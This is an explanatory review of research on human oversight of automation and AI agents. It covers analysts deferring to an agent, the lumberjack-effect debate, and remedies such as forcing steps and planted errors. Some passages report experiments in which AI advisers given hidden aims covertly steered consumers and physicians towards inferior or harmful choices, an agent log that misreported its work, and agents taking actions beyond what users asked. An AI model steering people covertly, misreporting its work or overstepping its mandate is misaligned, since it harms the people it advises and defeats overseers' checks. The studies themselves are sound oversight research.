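The researchers told the agent to argue for one side, and it seldom explained why a competent analyst might choose the other. An agent without such instructions might present both sides, but it would still have preferences. When the researchers ran the agent without an assigned side, it picked the same five options in 91% of runs. If each choice had been a coin toss, any given set of five would have come up in about 3% of runs.

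The trial used a single task with made-up data, so no real farm depended on the answer. KIberblick also notes that the participants knew the statistical methods but were new to the subject, and that nearly a third had at most two years' experience in data analysis. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started, which weakens the protection against choosing a method to fit the results. The late registration hardly matters for the main finding, because the effect was so large (72 points), but it matters more for the uncertain finding about the recommendation.

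The analysts also had little independent information to contribute, because the trial gave them the same data as the agent and they had no experience of the cooperative. In a real project, an analyst could have phoned the board to ask what it meant by productivity, as the reactor operator phones the pump house. The trial therefore shows how readily people adopt an agent's view when they have no information beyond the agent's. An analyst with years of farming experience might have resisted more.

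Following the agent may not have made the work worse. Eleven of the study's 61 analysts chose to work without AI. IT之家 reports serious flaws in method or code in 55% of the analyses done without the agent (roughly six of 11) and 6% of those done with it (roughly three of 50). The median time was 90 minutes without the agent and 65 with it. A gap in flaws this large is unlikely to be luck, but because the analysts chose whether to use the agent, those who declined may have differed in skill or in how they worked. If the agent did cause the improvement, it prevented errors while taking over much of the judgement.

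### The human share in the analysts' choices

The trial's result can serve to illustrate Douer and Meyer's formula, with a simplifying assumption that the analysts chose each option half the time. H(Z) is then 1 bit. If their choice matched the agent's leaning 86% of the time, the remaining uncertainty is:

H(Z | leaning) = −0.86 log₂ 0.86 − 0.14 log₂ 0.14 ≈ 0.58 bits

The human share is therefore 0.58 / 1, or about 0.58. It is this high, even though people went along with a coin flip 86% of the time, because entropy falls slowly at first as agreement rises above 50%.

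| Agreement with the machine | Human share |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 |
| 70% | 0.88 |
| 86% | 0.58 |
| 95% | 0.29 |
| 99% | 0.08 |

A simpler way of counting gives a much lower human share of 28%. Suppose that participants followed the agent on 72% of the choices, whatever it favoured, and ignored it on the other 28%. Half of their independent choices would match its leaning by luck, so total agreement would be 72% + 14% = 86%. The formula gives 0.58 because someone who knows only the agent's leaning cannot tell which choices the person will make independently, and all of that uncertainty counts towards the human share.

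The figure of 0.58 is also too high if "machine" means everything the agent supplied. The agent took sides, but it also wrote code and produced estimates, and some participants may have gone against its leaning because of a number it had calculated. Knowing that number would make their choice easier to predict. But the participants' questions also influenced what the agent wrote, and the formula does not count this as a human contribution. The formula works best when information flows only from the machine to the person, as it did with the red and green squares.

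### Influence without merit

The measure captures how much influence people have but not whether they use it well. Suppose a machine is right 95% of the time, and the two possible answers are equally common. Four people who have the final decision might compare as follows:

| What the person does | Human share | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 95% |
| Corrects every error and changes nothing else | 0.29 | 100% |
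| Reverses one decision in ten at random | 0.47 | 86% |
| Ignores the machine and tosses a coin | 1 | 50% |

A person who changes the machine's output at random has a larger share than a perfect reviewer, because random changes are harder to predict from that output. A regulator who required a minimum human share could therefore reward mistakes.

Something like this happened to Douer and Meyer's less accurate students. With the more accurate aid, their share was 46%, nearly four times the ideal, but they distinguished good items from defective ones less well than the aid did alone. Their performance was equivalent to being right about 84% of the time, compared with 87% for the aid, so they would have done better to follow the colour and ignore the rectangles.

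Comparing a person's measured share with the ideal share for someone of the same ability partly solves this problem. A measured share of 46% against an ideal of 12% suggests that the person interferes too much, and one far below the ideal would suggest that useful knowledge is going unused. But a person whose share matches the ideal can still make bad decisions by using their influence on the wrong cases. To calculate the ideal, a researcher needs to know how accurate the person and the machine are and how harmful each kind of error is. That is practical for rectangles on a screen, but the analysts' choices had no correct answers, so nobody could say how accurate either side was.

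Douer and Meyer say their model describes human involvement, and they do not recommend any particular amount of it. It is a separate question, with its own evidence, whether a person and a machine together outperform the better of the two alone.

### Advisers with hidden aims

The analysts' choices were all defensible, so a reviewer who deferred to the agent did no obvious harm. A stricter test is whether people still follow a machine that steers them towards a worse option.

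Sabour, Liu and colleagues published such an experiment in the journal PNAS in September 2026, after an earlier version in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025). Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes the published study in detail. The 233 participants considered everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a close friend. Each scenario had four options, one of which the researchers had designed to be the best. Participants rated the options, discussed them with an AI adviser for at least ten turns, and rated them again.

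One adviser was neutral. The second had a hidden aim. Under its instructions, it scored 100 points if the user ended up preferring a particular inferior option, 50 for another inferior option and none for the best. A third had the same aim and a set of established techniques for influencing people.

The advisers with hidden aims raised the odds of preferring an inferior option by a factor of about five to eight. For a person with a 20% chance of preferring one, multiplying the odds by five would raise that chance to about 56%. The largest measured shift was 38 percentage points for financial decisions and 20 for emotional ones. The persuasion techniques did not reliably add to the effect.

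Most participants still called these advisers helpful. In the financial scenarios, 86.8% and 78.9% said so of the two advisers with hidden aims, compared with 97.5% for the neutral one. In the emotional scenarios, the figures were 86.5% and 75.6%, compared with 87.2%. People's satisfaction with advice is therefore poor evidence that it served them, although some participants mentioned unprompted that the adviser might have ulterior motives.

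The decisions were hypothetical, the participants had no special knowledge of fitness trackers or friendships, and the advisers had the participants' personality profiles. An expert at work might be harder to mislead. *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence* (Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 225 neurocritical care physicians from 42 countries, who made decisions about real, anonymised cases in their field. Each physician used the same AI model under two sets of instructions, one to steer them towards the correct options and one to steer them towards harmful ones. A panel of experts had agreed in advance which options were correct and which were harmful.

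| | Helpful instructions | Harmful instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful decisions | 2% | 49% |
| Correct decisions | 83% | 25% |
| Physicians who made at least one harmful decision | 21 | 190 |

Clinical experience gave no clear protection. Of the 190 physicians who made harmful decisions under the harmful instructions, 141 reported nothing unusual about the AI, and only two physicians suspected systematic steering. The study compared two versions of an AI assistant, so it does not show how the physicians would have done alone. But they had relevant training, and other experts agreed on the answers to the cases. Evidently, physicians can have information that could correct the machine and still not use it.

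Both experiments used AI instructed to mislead, so they do not measure how often ordinary systems mislead people. But they show that a person's approval is weak protection against a system with the wrong aim if the person forms an opinion by talking to it.

### Why independence matters

A second opinion can catch errors only where it differs from the first. Suppose a machine misses 10% of faults and a person working separately also misses 10%. If their misses are unrelated, together they miss only 1% of faults. If the person always copies the machine, they miss 10%, the same as the machine alone. If the person follows the machine on 72% of faults and judges the rest independently, they miss 0.72 × 10% + 0.28 × 1%, or about 7.5%. Most of the benefit of the second opinion is lost, even though the person is no less able.

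Some people may also miss things with a machine's help that they would have noticed on their own. The Transmitter describes a study of 50 professional mammogram readers, in which the six most skilled were significantly worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used a computer aid. Six readers are too few to support a general rule, but the result is what one would expect if the aid drew their attention away from signs that only they could recognise.

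Copying is harder to detect when the decision has no wrong answer. Turner points out that an analysis can look sound, with all its code and calculations correct, yet depend on choices its author barely considered. KIberblick similarly notes that a reviewer who looks for mistakes will not object to measuring yield per hectare, because that choice is not a mistake.

The problem grows when many people use the same model. If ten teams study the farm advice service separately and nine recommend closing it, a board would normally treat that as strong evidence, but if all ten used an agent that picks the same options in 91% of runs, their agreement may be little more than one opinion repeated. Herdağdelen and colleagues warn that this could create a false consensus, including in research on whether AI systems are safe, where people may be using a model to check its own work.

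## Disputed: does more automation make takeovers worse?

Many human-factors researchers believe that a higher degree of automation improves performance while the machine works but worsens it when the machine fails. If they are right, a reactor operator whose controller chooses and carries out every valve change will usually run the plant better than one whose controller only plots the temperature, but will cope worse when the controller stops. Christopher Wickens, one of the psychologists who proposed the four stages of automation, calls this the lumberjack effect. *The higher the tree, the harder it falls* (Wickens, 2021) compares the degree of automation to the height of a tree and the automation's failure to the tree's fall.

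Critics accept that people can take over badly from automation, but doubt that each increase in automation makes takeovers worse. The crash of flight 447 doesn't settle the question, because nobody knows how the same crew would have handled the takeover if they had been flying with a simpler autopilot that night.

Endsley makes a stronger claim in *From Here to Autonomy* (2017), a review of research on how people oversee autonomous systems. As a system does more or becomes more reliable, Endsley argues, its operators become less aware of what is happening and less able to take over. Endsley calls this the automation conundrum. The 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh doesn't fit the claim about reliability well, because people also missed failures when the automation was consistently unreliable.

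A more reliable controller can reduce accidents even if it makes takeovers worse. Suppose a controller fails ten times a year and its operators recover from 95% of the failures, for an average of 0.5 accidents a year. If a better controller fails once a year and operators recover from only 70% of its failures, the average falls to 0.3. The better controller would cause more accidents than the first only if operators recovered from fewer than half of its failures. Designers therefore need to know how much worse takeovers get.

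### The evidence from 18 experiments

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020), in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, describe the 2014 meta-analysis they used to test the effect ("DOA" stands for degree of automation). It covers 18 studies that compared at least two degrees of automation. Few of these studies reported the size of their effects, so the researchers ranked each study's conditions by how much the machine did and again by outcome. They counted two conditions as tied unless the difference between them was statistically significant.

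They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings match, −1 if one is the reverse of the other and around 0 if they are unrelated. The table shows the average across studies. The last column is the probability of a result at least that strong if the degree of automation made no difference.

| Outcome | Studies | Average tau | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 | below 0.1% |
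| Performance after it failed | 9 | −0.34 | 3% |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 5% |
| Workload, as rated by the participants | 12 | −0.24 | 6% |

All four results are in the direction the lumberjack effect predicts, but the evidence for the benefit is much stronger than for the harm. Only five of the nine studies found that more automation worsened performance after a failure. The researchers also used one-sided tests, which count only results in the predicted direction. Two-sided tests would double the probabilities, to about 6% for performance after a failure and 10% for awareness.

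Tau doesn't measure the size of an effect either. Suppose takeovers from three increasing degrees of automation take 4.0, 4.2 and 4.4 seconds. Tau is −1 if all the differences are significant, and it would still be −1 if the times were 4, 12 and 40 seconds. So the meta-analysis can't provide the recovery rates a designer would need for a calculation like the one above. It may also miss real effects, because a difference counts as a tie if the study was too small to detect it.

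The researchers then looked for a point at which the losses grow, and placed it between analysing information and choosing an action. A controller crosses this line when it goes from predicting when the reactor will reach 95 °C to recommending that the valve be opened. In six studies comparing the two sides, the average tau for performance after a failure was −0.90. The researchers suggest that people who choose actions themselves stay more aware of the situation, which helps them when the automation breaks down. They advise designers who are worried about takeovers to leave people some part in choosing and carrying out actions.

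The −0.90 figure is weaker evidence than it appears. The researchers searched for the line after seeing the results, and only two of the six studies measured performance after a failure. The same three people ran both of those studies, and two of them also worked on the meta-analysis. In Endsley and Kaber's 1999 experiment, awareness was higher when the computer selected the option, which also complicates the explanation.

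Fourteen of the 18 studies used students as participants, and only three used experts. Wickens and colleagues call the lack of real operators in realistic settings an obvious drawback. When the automation fails, a student who has practised a simulated task for an hour has neither years of experience to fall back on nor colleagues to notice what they have missed.

### Licensed crews in a nuclear simulator

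*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) tested the lumberjack effect on licensed nuclear operators in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a plant's control room and the behaviour of its systems. Eight crews of three worked with a computerised procedure system, which helps operators carry out a fixed series of steps. Each crew did one session by hand and three with increasing degrees of automation.

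In each of the four sessions, the crew began with a routine test of the pressure relief valves, which took about half an hour. One valve stuck open, a different one each session, and the procedure system could not go on to its next step. The crew was supposed to close another valve, called a block valve, to stop the plant from losing coolant and cooling too fast. The researchers then introduced a disturbance, such as a leak or an electrical fault, and then an automatic reactor shutdown. Both made the plant rely on the pressure relief system again, so the crew had to deal with the stuck valve each time.

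Jamieson and Skraaning found no significant effect of the degree of automation on workload or on how the crews handled the fault. Awareness rose with more automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. They concluded that designers should be cautious about applying results from simple laboratory tasks to complex work.

Jamieson and Skraaning had already given a theoretical reason for this caution in a reply to Kaber, Endsley's co-author on the 1999 experiment. They argue that simple and complex systems differ in kind, because a complex system's behaviour emerges from interactions among its parts and is essentially unpredictable. In their view, adding more displays to a laboratory task would not make it comparable to a power plant. But if complex systems are that hard to predict, the result from one nuclear procedure may not apply to cockpits either, or even to other work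 in the same control room.

### Too few crews and too little surprise

Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment was not a proper test of the effect. Endsley later agreed with most of their objections and added others. Endsley and Wickens's group both argue that eight crews may be too few to detect a difference.

Suppose more automation delays crews by 36 seconds on average, and the delay varies between crews with a standard deviation of 30 seconds. A simple comparison of two conditions with eight crews would have about an 80% chance of detecting the delay. If the average delay were 18 seconds, the chance would be only about 30%, although 18 seconds could matter a great deal in an emergency.

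In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered with a larger analysis that included two more scenarios from the same series of experiments. They again found no significant effect on response time (p = 0.78) or task performance (p = 0.70), and put the analysis's statistical power, the chance of detecting a real effect, at 94%. This makes a large effect in those scenarios unlikely. But power is lower for smaller effects, so an analysis like this can easily miss a moderate one.

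Endsley also doubts that the crews were surprised, because after the first session they had good reason to expect another stuck valve. Jamieson and Skraaning reply that they randomised the order of the conditions and that the solution was far from obvious. Some crews found it, some tried less productive approaches and some never solved the problem.

The order was random so that no one degree of automation always came first, but a fourth stuck valve is still less surprising than the first. Only eight of the 32 sessions were a crew's first, an average of two for each degree of automation. Even in those, the opening test was meant to let the crew see the fault before the disturbance. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how crews manage a fault they have had a chance to notice than of how they respond when automation fails without warning, which is what the lumberjack effect is mainly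 about.

### Did the crews' awareness really improve?

Jamieson and Skraaning measured awareness by asking operators after each session how important eight plant readings had been, and comparing their answers with experts' answers. Wickens and colleagues object that this partly tests general knowledge of the plant. An operator may know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open. Endsley adds that by the end of a session, operators may have worked out what they did not understand when the fault occurred.

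Jamieson and Skraaning chose this method because they worried that freezing the simulator to ask questions, as Endsley's SAGAT does, would disrupt realistic work. They also argue that no awareness measure has been validated enough for process control, and that their critics apply a double standard. The 2014 meta-analysis counted some errors, such as following a machine's wrong advice, as signs of low awareness, which makes it harder to use as evidence that low awareness causes errors.

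The objection to the questionnaire is still strong, because someone taking over needs to know the plant's current state. The rise in scores means that crews with more automation agreed more closely with the experts about what had mattered. That agreement could help them learn from an event, but it does not show that they were ready for one.

The operators reported more out-of-the-loop problems as automation increased. Wickens and colleagues think these reports deserved more weight. Jamieson and Skraaning reply that the operators may have disliked the automation or found it unfamiliar. Alternatively, the crews may have lost touch with the process but made up for it through experience and teamwork. Both the ratings and the lack of a performance effect would then be accurate, and the same automation could still cause trouble for a less experienced crew.

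Endsley argues that even a real rise in awareness would not contradict the lumberjack effect, because the attention that automation frees helps awareness only until other tasks compete for it. Endsley thought the nuclear crews had no such tasks. Jamieson and Skraaning call this plainly wrong, because the crews had to watch for and diagnose other problems at the same time.

Research on driving suggests that the kind of competing task matters. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review that includes a meta-analysis, compared cars that only control their speed and distance with cars that do most of the driving. With both kinds of automation, drivers were less aware than in manual driving when they did something unrelated to driving, and highly automated cars give them more opportunity to do so. The nuclear crews' other tasks concerned the same plant, so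 shifting attention from the procedure to those tasks could still help them understand what was happening, whereas a driver who turns to a phone learns nothing about the road.

Newer driving research also describes a mixed picture. Vasta and Biondi (2025) report in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* that some earlier studies found that drivers looked away from the road much more with partial automation on, while others did not. In nuclear research, the 2025 study *Levels of Automation for a Computer-Based Procedure for Simulated Nuclear Power Plant* concentrates on workload and trust. Those may influence a takeover, but an operator who trusts the system and feels relaxed can still take over well or badly.

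### Accidents and weak trends

Endsley also cites evidence from outside the laboratory, classifying 58% of 26 automation-related aircraft accidents and incidents as involving low awareness from being out of the loop. This is good evidence that the problem affects experienced pilots in real aircraft, but weak evidence that more automation makes it worse, because the list leaves out flights on which crews took over successfully and does not compare aircraft with different degrees of automation.

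Three realistic or semi-realistic experiments that Jamieson and Skraaning cite against the lumberjack effect may weakly support it. One had only six participants and another had three in each condition. In the third, 20 experienced air traffic controllers tended to do better by hand than with an unreliable aid. Endsley points out that all three trends were in the predicted direction, though none was statistically significant (p = 0.16, 0.07 and 0.14). These results are too weak either to establish the effect or to reject it.

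The two sides disagree partly because they interpret the lumberjack effect differently. Endsley takes it to mean that more automation makes trouble more likely, though many operators will still cope. On that reading, a few negative studies would not refute it. Jamieson and Skraaning reply that its supporters present it as a general rule, and should either demonstrate it in realistic work or state the conditions under which it applies.

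Endsley is right that one small experiment cannot refute a claim about probabilities. But the claim implies an average difference that a large enough experiment would detect. If supporters explained away every negative result by pointing to good displays, skilled operators or a lack of competing tasks, those conditions would matter more to designers than the degree of automation.

### What counts as a failure

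Wickens and colleagues also object that the fault in the nuclear experiment was a stuck valve, while the procedure system did not break down or give bad advice. They would not expect more automation to worsen performance in that case, because a working aid might well help people manage a fault better the more it does. Endsley agrees with Jamieson and Skraaning on this point and considers the stuck valve representative of many real automation failures.

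In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), Skraaning and Jamieson argue that researchers define failure either too narrowly or too broadly. On a narrow definition, automation fails only when it breaks down or makes an error of its own. That would exclude flight 447, where ice blocked the speed probes and the autopilot disconnected as designed. It would also exclude a reactor controller that has no pump sensor and so, following its rules correctly, keeps opening the cooling valve after the pump has stopped. In both cases, the operator has to deal with automation that no longer does its job.

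A very broad definition counts any unexpected behaviour by the automation as a failure. Cooke, in *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, goes further and places failures within a whole system of people and machines. This approach suits accident investigations, which often find several causes in different parts of an organisation. It is less useful for experiments, where researchers must decide what will go wrong and when. Skraaning and Jamieson themselves warn that the term loses its value if it covers every bad outcome.

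How a study defines automation failure can change whether it finds that more automation makes takeovers worse. If a reactor's controller shuts down and sounds an alarm, the operator knows at once that they must take over. If it carries on with bad information, the operator first has to notice. More automation could make people slower to notice a hidden problem but have little effect on how well they respond to an alarm. Or it could erode their manual skill, so that they respond worse to an alarm but notice hidden problems about as quickly as before. A study that combined both kinds of failure might find no average effect even if one kind became much more dangerous.

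### An experiment that could settle the dispute

Both sides agree that trouble with automation is a real problem in safety-critical work, and both want more experiments with real operators. Wickens and colleagues say it is an open question whether the lumberjack effect applies to complex workplaces. Jamieson and Skraaning say research has found no reliable pattern there. These positions are closer than the tone of the exchange suggests. The two sides still disagree about how large the effect is, which kinds of work it applies to and which failures should count.

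A better experiment would put trained operators in a realistic simulator and test at least one degree of automation on each side of the line between analysing information and choosing actions. Crews would work normally for long enough to get used to the automation, then face a failure nobody had told them to expect. The automation would shut down obviously for some crews and carry on with bad data for others. The researchers would record performance before the failure as well as after it, which the nuclear study did not do.

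This question is hard to test mainly because a crew can be surprised by its first failure only once. Testing each crew at every degree of automation requires fewer crews, but most of the failures are then no longer a surprise. If each crew gets a single failure, researchers have to compare different crews. They would need about 34 crews, split evenly between two degrees of automation, for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of one standard deviation. For half a standard deviation, they would need about 128 crews. With three people in a crew, that is 384 licensed operators to test one kind of failure.

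No single plant could supply that many, but several could pool results from the simulator training their crews already do. The plants would have to agree beforehand on the smallest delay or drop in performance that would matter for safety. A measured difference close to zero would then support Jamieson and Skraaning only if its margin of error excluded a difference of that size.

Testing Endsley's conundrum would also require varying how reliable the automation is. Some crews would experience occasional failures before the final one, while others would use a system that had never failed. If the first group took over better, it could be because they had stayed more alert or because they had practised. Giving a third group the same practice on a different system could separate these explanations, because its members would know how to take over but have no reason to distrust the automation being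 tested.

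## Disputed: can better design restore good human input?

Even if more automation makes takeovers worse, designers may be able to prevent the harm without automating less. Norman (1989) argued in *The "Problem" of Automation* that poor feedback, not automation itself, causes the accidents people blame on "overautomation". Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi make a related argument about AI agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They think current agents wear out their overseers with too much material to approve and erode the skills they need to judge it, but that developers and employers could prevent much of this.

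The opposing view is that people cannot stay alert to rare errors for long, however well a designer presents them, so design only moves the problem. A question that makes a reviewer think hard about one decision may leave less attention for the next. The two camps overlap, since Mitchell and colleagues accept that fatigue is inevitable, and Norman wrote in a later essay that automation is most dangerous when it does nearly everything, because the people supervising it become complacent over hundreds or thousands of hours.

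### Norman's case against silent machines

In 1985 a China Airlines Boeing 747 slowly lost power in its outer right engine. The autopilot corrected for the pull to the right until it reached its limit. By then the crew had no time to find the cause, and the aircraft rolled and dived 31,500 feet before they recovered it.

Norman asks what would have happened if the first officer had been flying by hand. The captain would have been just as far from the controls, but the first officer would probably have remarked on having to correct more and more, and the captain would have looked for the reason. In another incident, an autopilot was silently correcting for a fuel leak when the second officer mentioned that the wrong tank was emptying. The second officer did not know why, but the remark prompted the captain to investigate, and the crew found the leak.

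Norman's third case is the 1979 crash of a commuter aircraft on Cape Cod, which he uses to show that people can lose track of a situation even without automation. The captain became incapacitated during the landing. The first officer had warned that the approach was too low and got no answer, which seemed normal because this captain rarely answered. The crash also weakens Norman's thought experiment, which assumes a talkative colleague.

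The fuel leak shows how hard it is to provide good feedback. The autopilot had turned the control wheel to the right to keep the aircraft level, so the pilots had evidence of the problem in front of them. In an informal simulator re-enactment that Norman took part in, the second officer missed the turned wheel despite having read the incident report. Norman's group concluded that the wheel was a poor cue. A sceptic could reply that every cue has to compete for attention with everything else in the cockpit, and Norman warned that designers already used too many alarms. He admitted that nobody yet knew how to build a machine that commented on its own work as naturally as a colleague does.

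### Displays that show the machine's state and reasons

AI agents can now comment on their work in fluent language, so researchers can test whether this helps people oversee them. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, of a web-browsing agent that lists its steps and reasons. In the first study, people used the agent to work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and ten of twelve attempts produced a wrong answer. One participant read in the agent's log that it had put three items in a shopping cart and believed it, although the browser showed only two.

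The researchers then built a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, by 0.65 standard deviations, but their accuracy barely improved (0.18). When they missed an error, they were also more confident than people with the old display that the agent was right (0.85). Twelve people are too few to rule out a moderate gain in accuracy. The extra confidence is still worrying, because people who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent had followed a reasonable process. Unlike a silent autopilot, an agent can give a fluent account of its work that reassures the people who should be checking it.

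Displays seem to help most when they make checking easy. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies, with a total of 731 participants, in which explanations reduced overreliance only if checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the task unaided. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people corrected an AI's mistakes less often when doing so took extra effort. A reactor operator would therefore probably gain more from a pump light next to the "approve" button than from a paragraph explaining the controller's request to open the valve. But the designer has to know in advance that the pump matters, and a prominent pump light could distract the operator from an unforeseen fault.

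### Asking for the person's own answer first

A reviewer who commits to an answer before seeing the machine's cannot simply copy it. Researchers call this a cognitive forcing function, a step that makes people think before they can accept advice. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three such steps on 199 people, who looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in three quarters of the meals. Some people immediately saw its suggestion and an explanation. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button to see the suggestion.

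| People who picked the right ingredient to replace | No AI | Suggestion at once | Forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals that the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

When people saw wrong advice immediately, their accuracy fell by 41 percentage points, and the three forcing steps reduced that loss by 19 points. The steps did not differ significantly from one another, so there was no clear evidence that answering first worked better than a short wait.

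The forcing steps did not improve overall accuracy. The figures imply that people with a forcing step were slightly less accurate on the meals that the AI got right, at about 67% compared with 72%. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much worse it is to follow bad advice than to ignore good advice. People also rated the versions with forcing steps as more complex, which gives a company a commercial reason to leave the steps out.

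Later tests have been less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* cites a study of 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three forcing steps failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) asked 214 people to review an AI's plans and drafts for writing tasks, some of which contained deliberate errors. Before judging the work, some answered questions about the plan's assumptions, some considered what would happen if a step changed, some did both, and the rest did neither.

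In the experiment by Ghosh and colleagues, people who got questions about assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts, but the difference was significant only in comparison with the what-if group, not with people who got no questions. When the researchers adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the assumptions group was less accurate than the group without questions. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the questions about assumptions reduced overreliance most effectively, but these results give designers little reason to expect that such questions will help.

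Answering first also works only if people stand by their answers. In Anthropic's coin-flip trial, analysts who had already taken a position still switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed. Recording the first answer would at least show how often reviewers change their minds, and in which direction.

### Planting errors to test reviewers

Airport security software sometimes adds the image of a weapon to the X-ray of a real bag, then shows the screener whether they caught it. Mitchell and colleagues propose the same for AI agents. The system would insert known errors into the agent's output, and a reviewer who missed too many would get a break, a different task or more training.

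The method measures attention well because someone knows the right answer in advance. *EduPanel* (2026) used it to test how well experts could check an AI system that rates teaching videos. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 29% of two-point errors and 55% of four-point errors. But they often kept their own ratings even when they disagreed with the AI's. They revised 21% of their ratings after a planted error and 17% after a correct output. A workplace that counted only objections would overestimate how much the reviewers changed.

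Planted errors could also improve attention by making errors more common. In the earlier example of a reviewer who weighs how bad each kind of mistake would be, one command in 2,000 was dangerous, and the reviewer caught 74% of the dangerous commands and refused 9% of the safe ones. If the system replaced nine safe commands in every 2,000 with planted dangerous ones, one in 200 would be dangerous. The same reviewer would then catch 96% of the dangerous commands, provided that missing a planted one mattered to them as much as missing a real one, but would also refuse 42% of the safe ones. Planting errors can therefore make people more suspicious without making them better at recognising danger.

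Testing an individual reviewer takes time. A reviewer who gets one planted error each working day sees about 20 in a month. If they catch half, the margin of error on that rate is about 22 percentage points either way, too wide to distinguish an average reviewer from a fairly poor one. Reviewers may also learn to recognise the planted errors. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance that an employer could misuse to judge people's performance.

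### Fewer and better-timed interruptions

Asking people to review fewer decisions could catch more errors if each request uses up some of their attention. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches this conclusion with a model in which reviewers tire as requests accumulate. The model involved no human reviewers, so the result depends on its assumptions about fatigue.

Asking a reviewer about fewer actions helps only if the filter that selects them picks out enough of the dangerous ones. Suppose a reviewer catches 17% of dangerous actions among the first 50 requests and 5% after that, roughly as in Anthropic's trial. If an agent asks about all of its 100 actions, and the dangerous ones are spread evenly, the reviewer catches 11% of them. If it asks only about the 20 that a filter ranks as riskiest, and these include 90% of the dangerous ones, the reviewer catches about 15%. But if the 20 include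 less than about 65% of the dangerous ones, the reviewer would catch more by being asked about all 100.

Letting users decide in advance when they want to be asked did not work well in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, none of them software professionals, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused each action, another had an AI model review the actions, and the third set a standing rule (allow, ask or never) for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

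The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but they also let more of the unwanted actions through. About 60% went ahead, compared with about 40% when people judged every action (a difference of 20 points, 95% confidence interval 8 to 32). People chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, then approved most of what the agent asked about. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead, 133 had a person's approval. Total time, including the time to set the rules, was not reliably shorter.

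Yan compared whole systems, so the cause of the difference is unclear. Nearly 40% of the actions were unwanted and the day was short, so the experiment is weak evidence about how a reviewer would perform when only one command in 2,000 is dangerous and it appears at the end of a long shift. But it does show that fewer prompts do not automatically lead to more careful answers.

When people give input may matter more than how often they give it. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, who did much of their oversight before the agent started, by setting limits and working out a plan with it. One conversation about a plan can replace many prompts about single commands. Mitchell and colleagues point out as a weakness that developers treated the plan as a reliable guide to what the agent would do.

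### Intermediate and adaptive automation

Designers can also keep people involved by leaving them part of the work. Kaber and Endsley proposed this for chemical plants and similar processes in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (1997). Their evidence appears to come from an experiment they published more fully in 1999. In it, 30 students had to eliminate coloured boxes before the boxes reached the centre of a screen. In some sessions, the automation handed control back to the students three times without warning, for a minute each time.

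The students dealt with fewer boxes when the computer suggested strategies as well as helping to carry them out, perhaps because they had to consider its ideas along with their own. But the help that improved their ordinary work also made them worse at recovering from failures, so a designer has to decide whether ordinary performance or recovery matters more.

Adaptive automation changes the division of work during the task. For example, a reactor's controller could hand the cooling valve to the operator for ten minutes after a quiet hour, and take it back when several alarms sound at once. The 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh gives this some indirect support. People caught more failures when the automation's reliability changed every ten minutes, but the experiment did not vary who did the work. Every planned handover also carries the risks of any takeover, and an operator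 who loses track of the schedule may think the controller is controlling the valve when it is not.

### Rotation and manual practice

Because attention is limited, an employer could move people between tasks, replacing whoever is watching a display after half an hour, before their attention fades. But each new watcher needs time to get a feel for the process. If each one overlaps with the last for 15 minutes, every hour of watching takes 90 minutes of paid work. Without the overlap, the watcher is always fresh but may not know what happened an hour ago.

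Manual practice addresses lost skill instead. If an automatic controller leaves an operator only ten hard disturbances a year, handing back 20 routine ones would triple the operator's practice but add no experience of hard cases. Since the Boeing 747 pilots had kept their manual skills better than their diagnostic ones, an hour in a simulator that presents unfamiliar faults would probably be more useful than another hour of routine manual control. Simulator training also avoids the risk of practising on a real plant, though it still takes up the operator's time.

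### What Mitchell and colleagues propose

Mitchell and colleagues argue for combining many of these remedies. They also say that reviewers should know the subject, should not benefit if the output is approved, and should not have to meet targets that penalize careful reading. A primer published by the Social Science Research Council, based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, similarly argues against leaving oversight to the individual user.

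The evidence for the proposals varies widely:

| Proposal | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Answer before seeing the AI's advice, or choose whether to see it | Tested: people copied fewer errors but were no more accurate overall |
| Answer questions before approving | Tested on AI plans: no clear gain |
| Limit what the agent may do without approval | Tested with users' own rules: fewer prompts, more unwanted actions |
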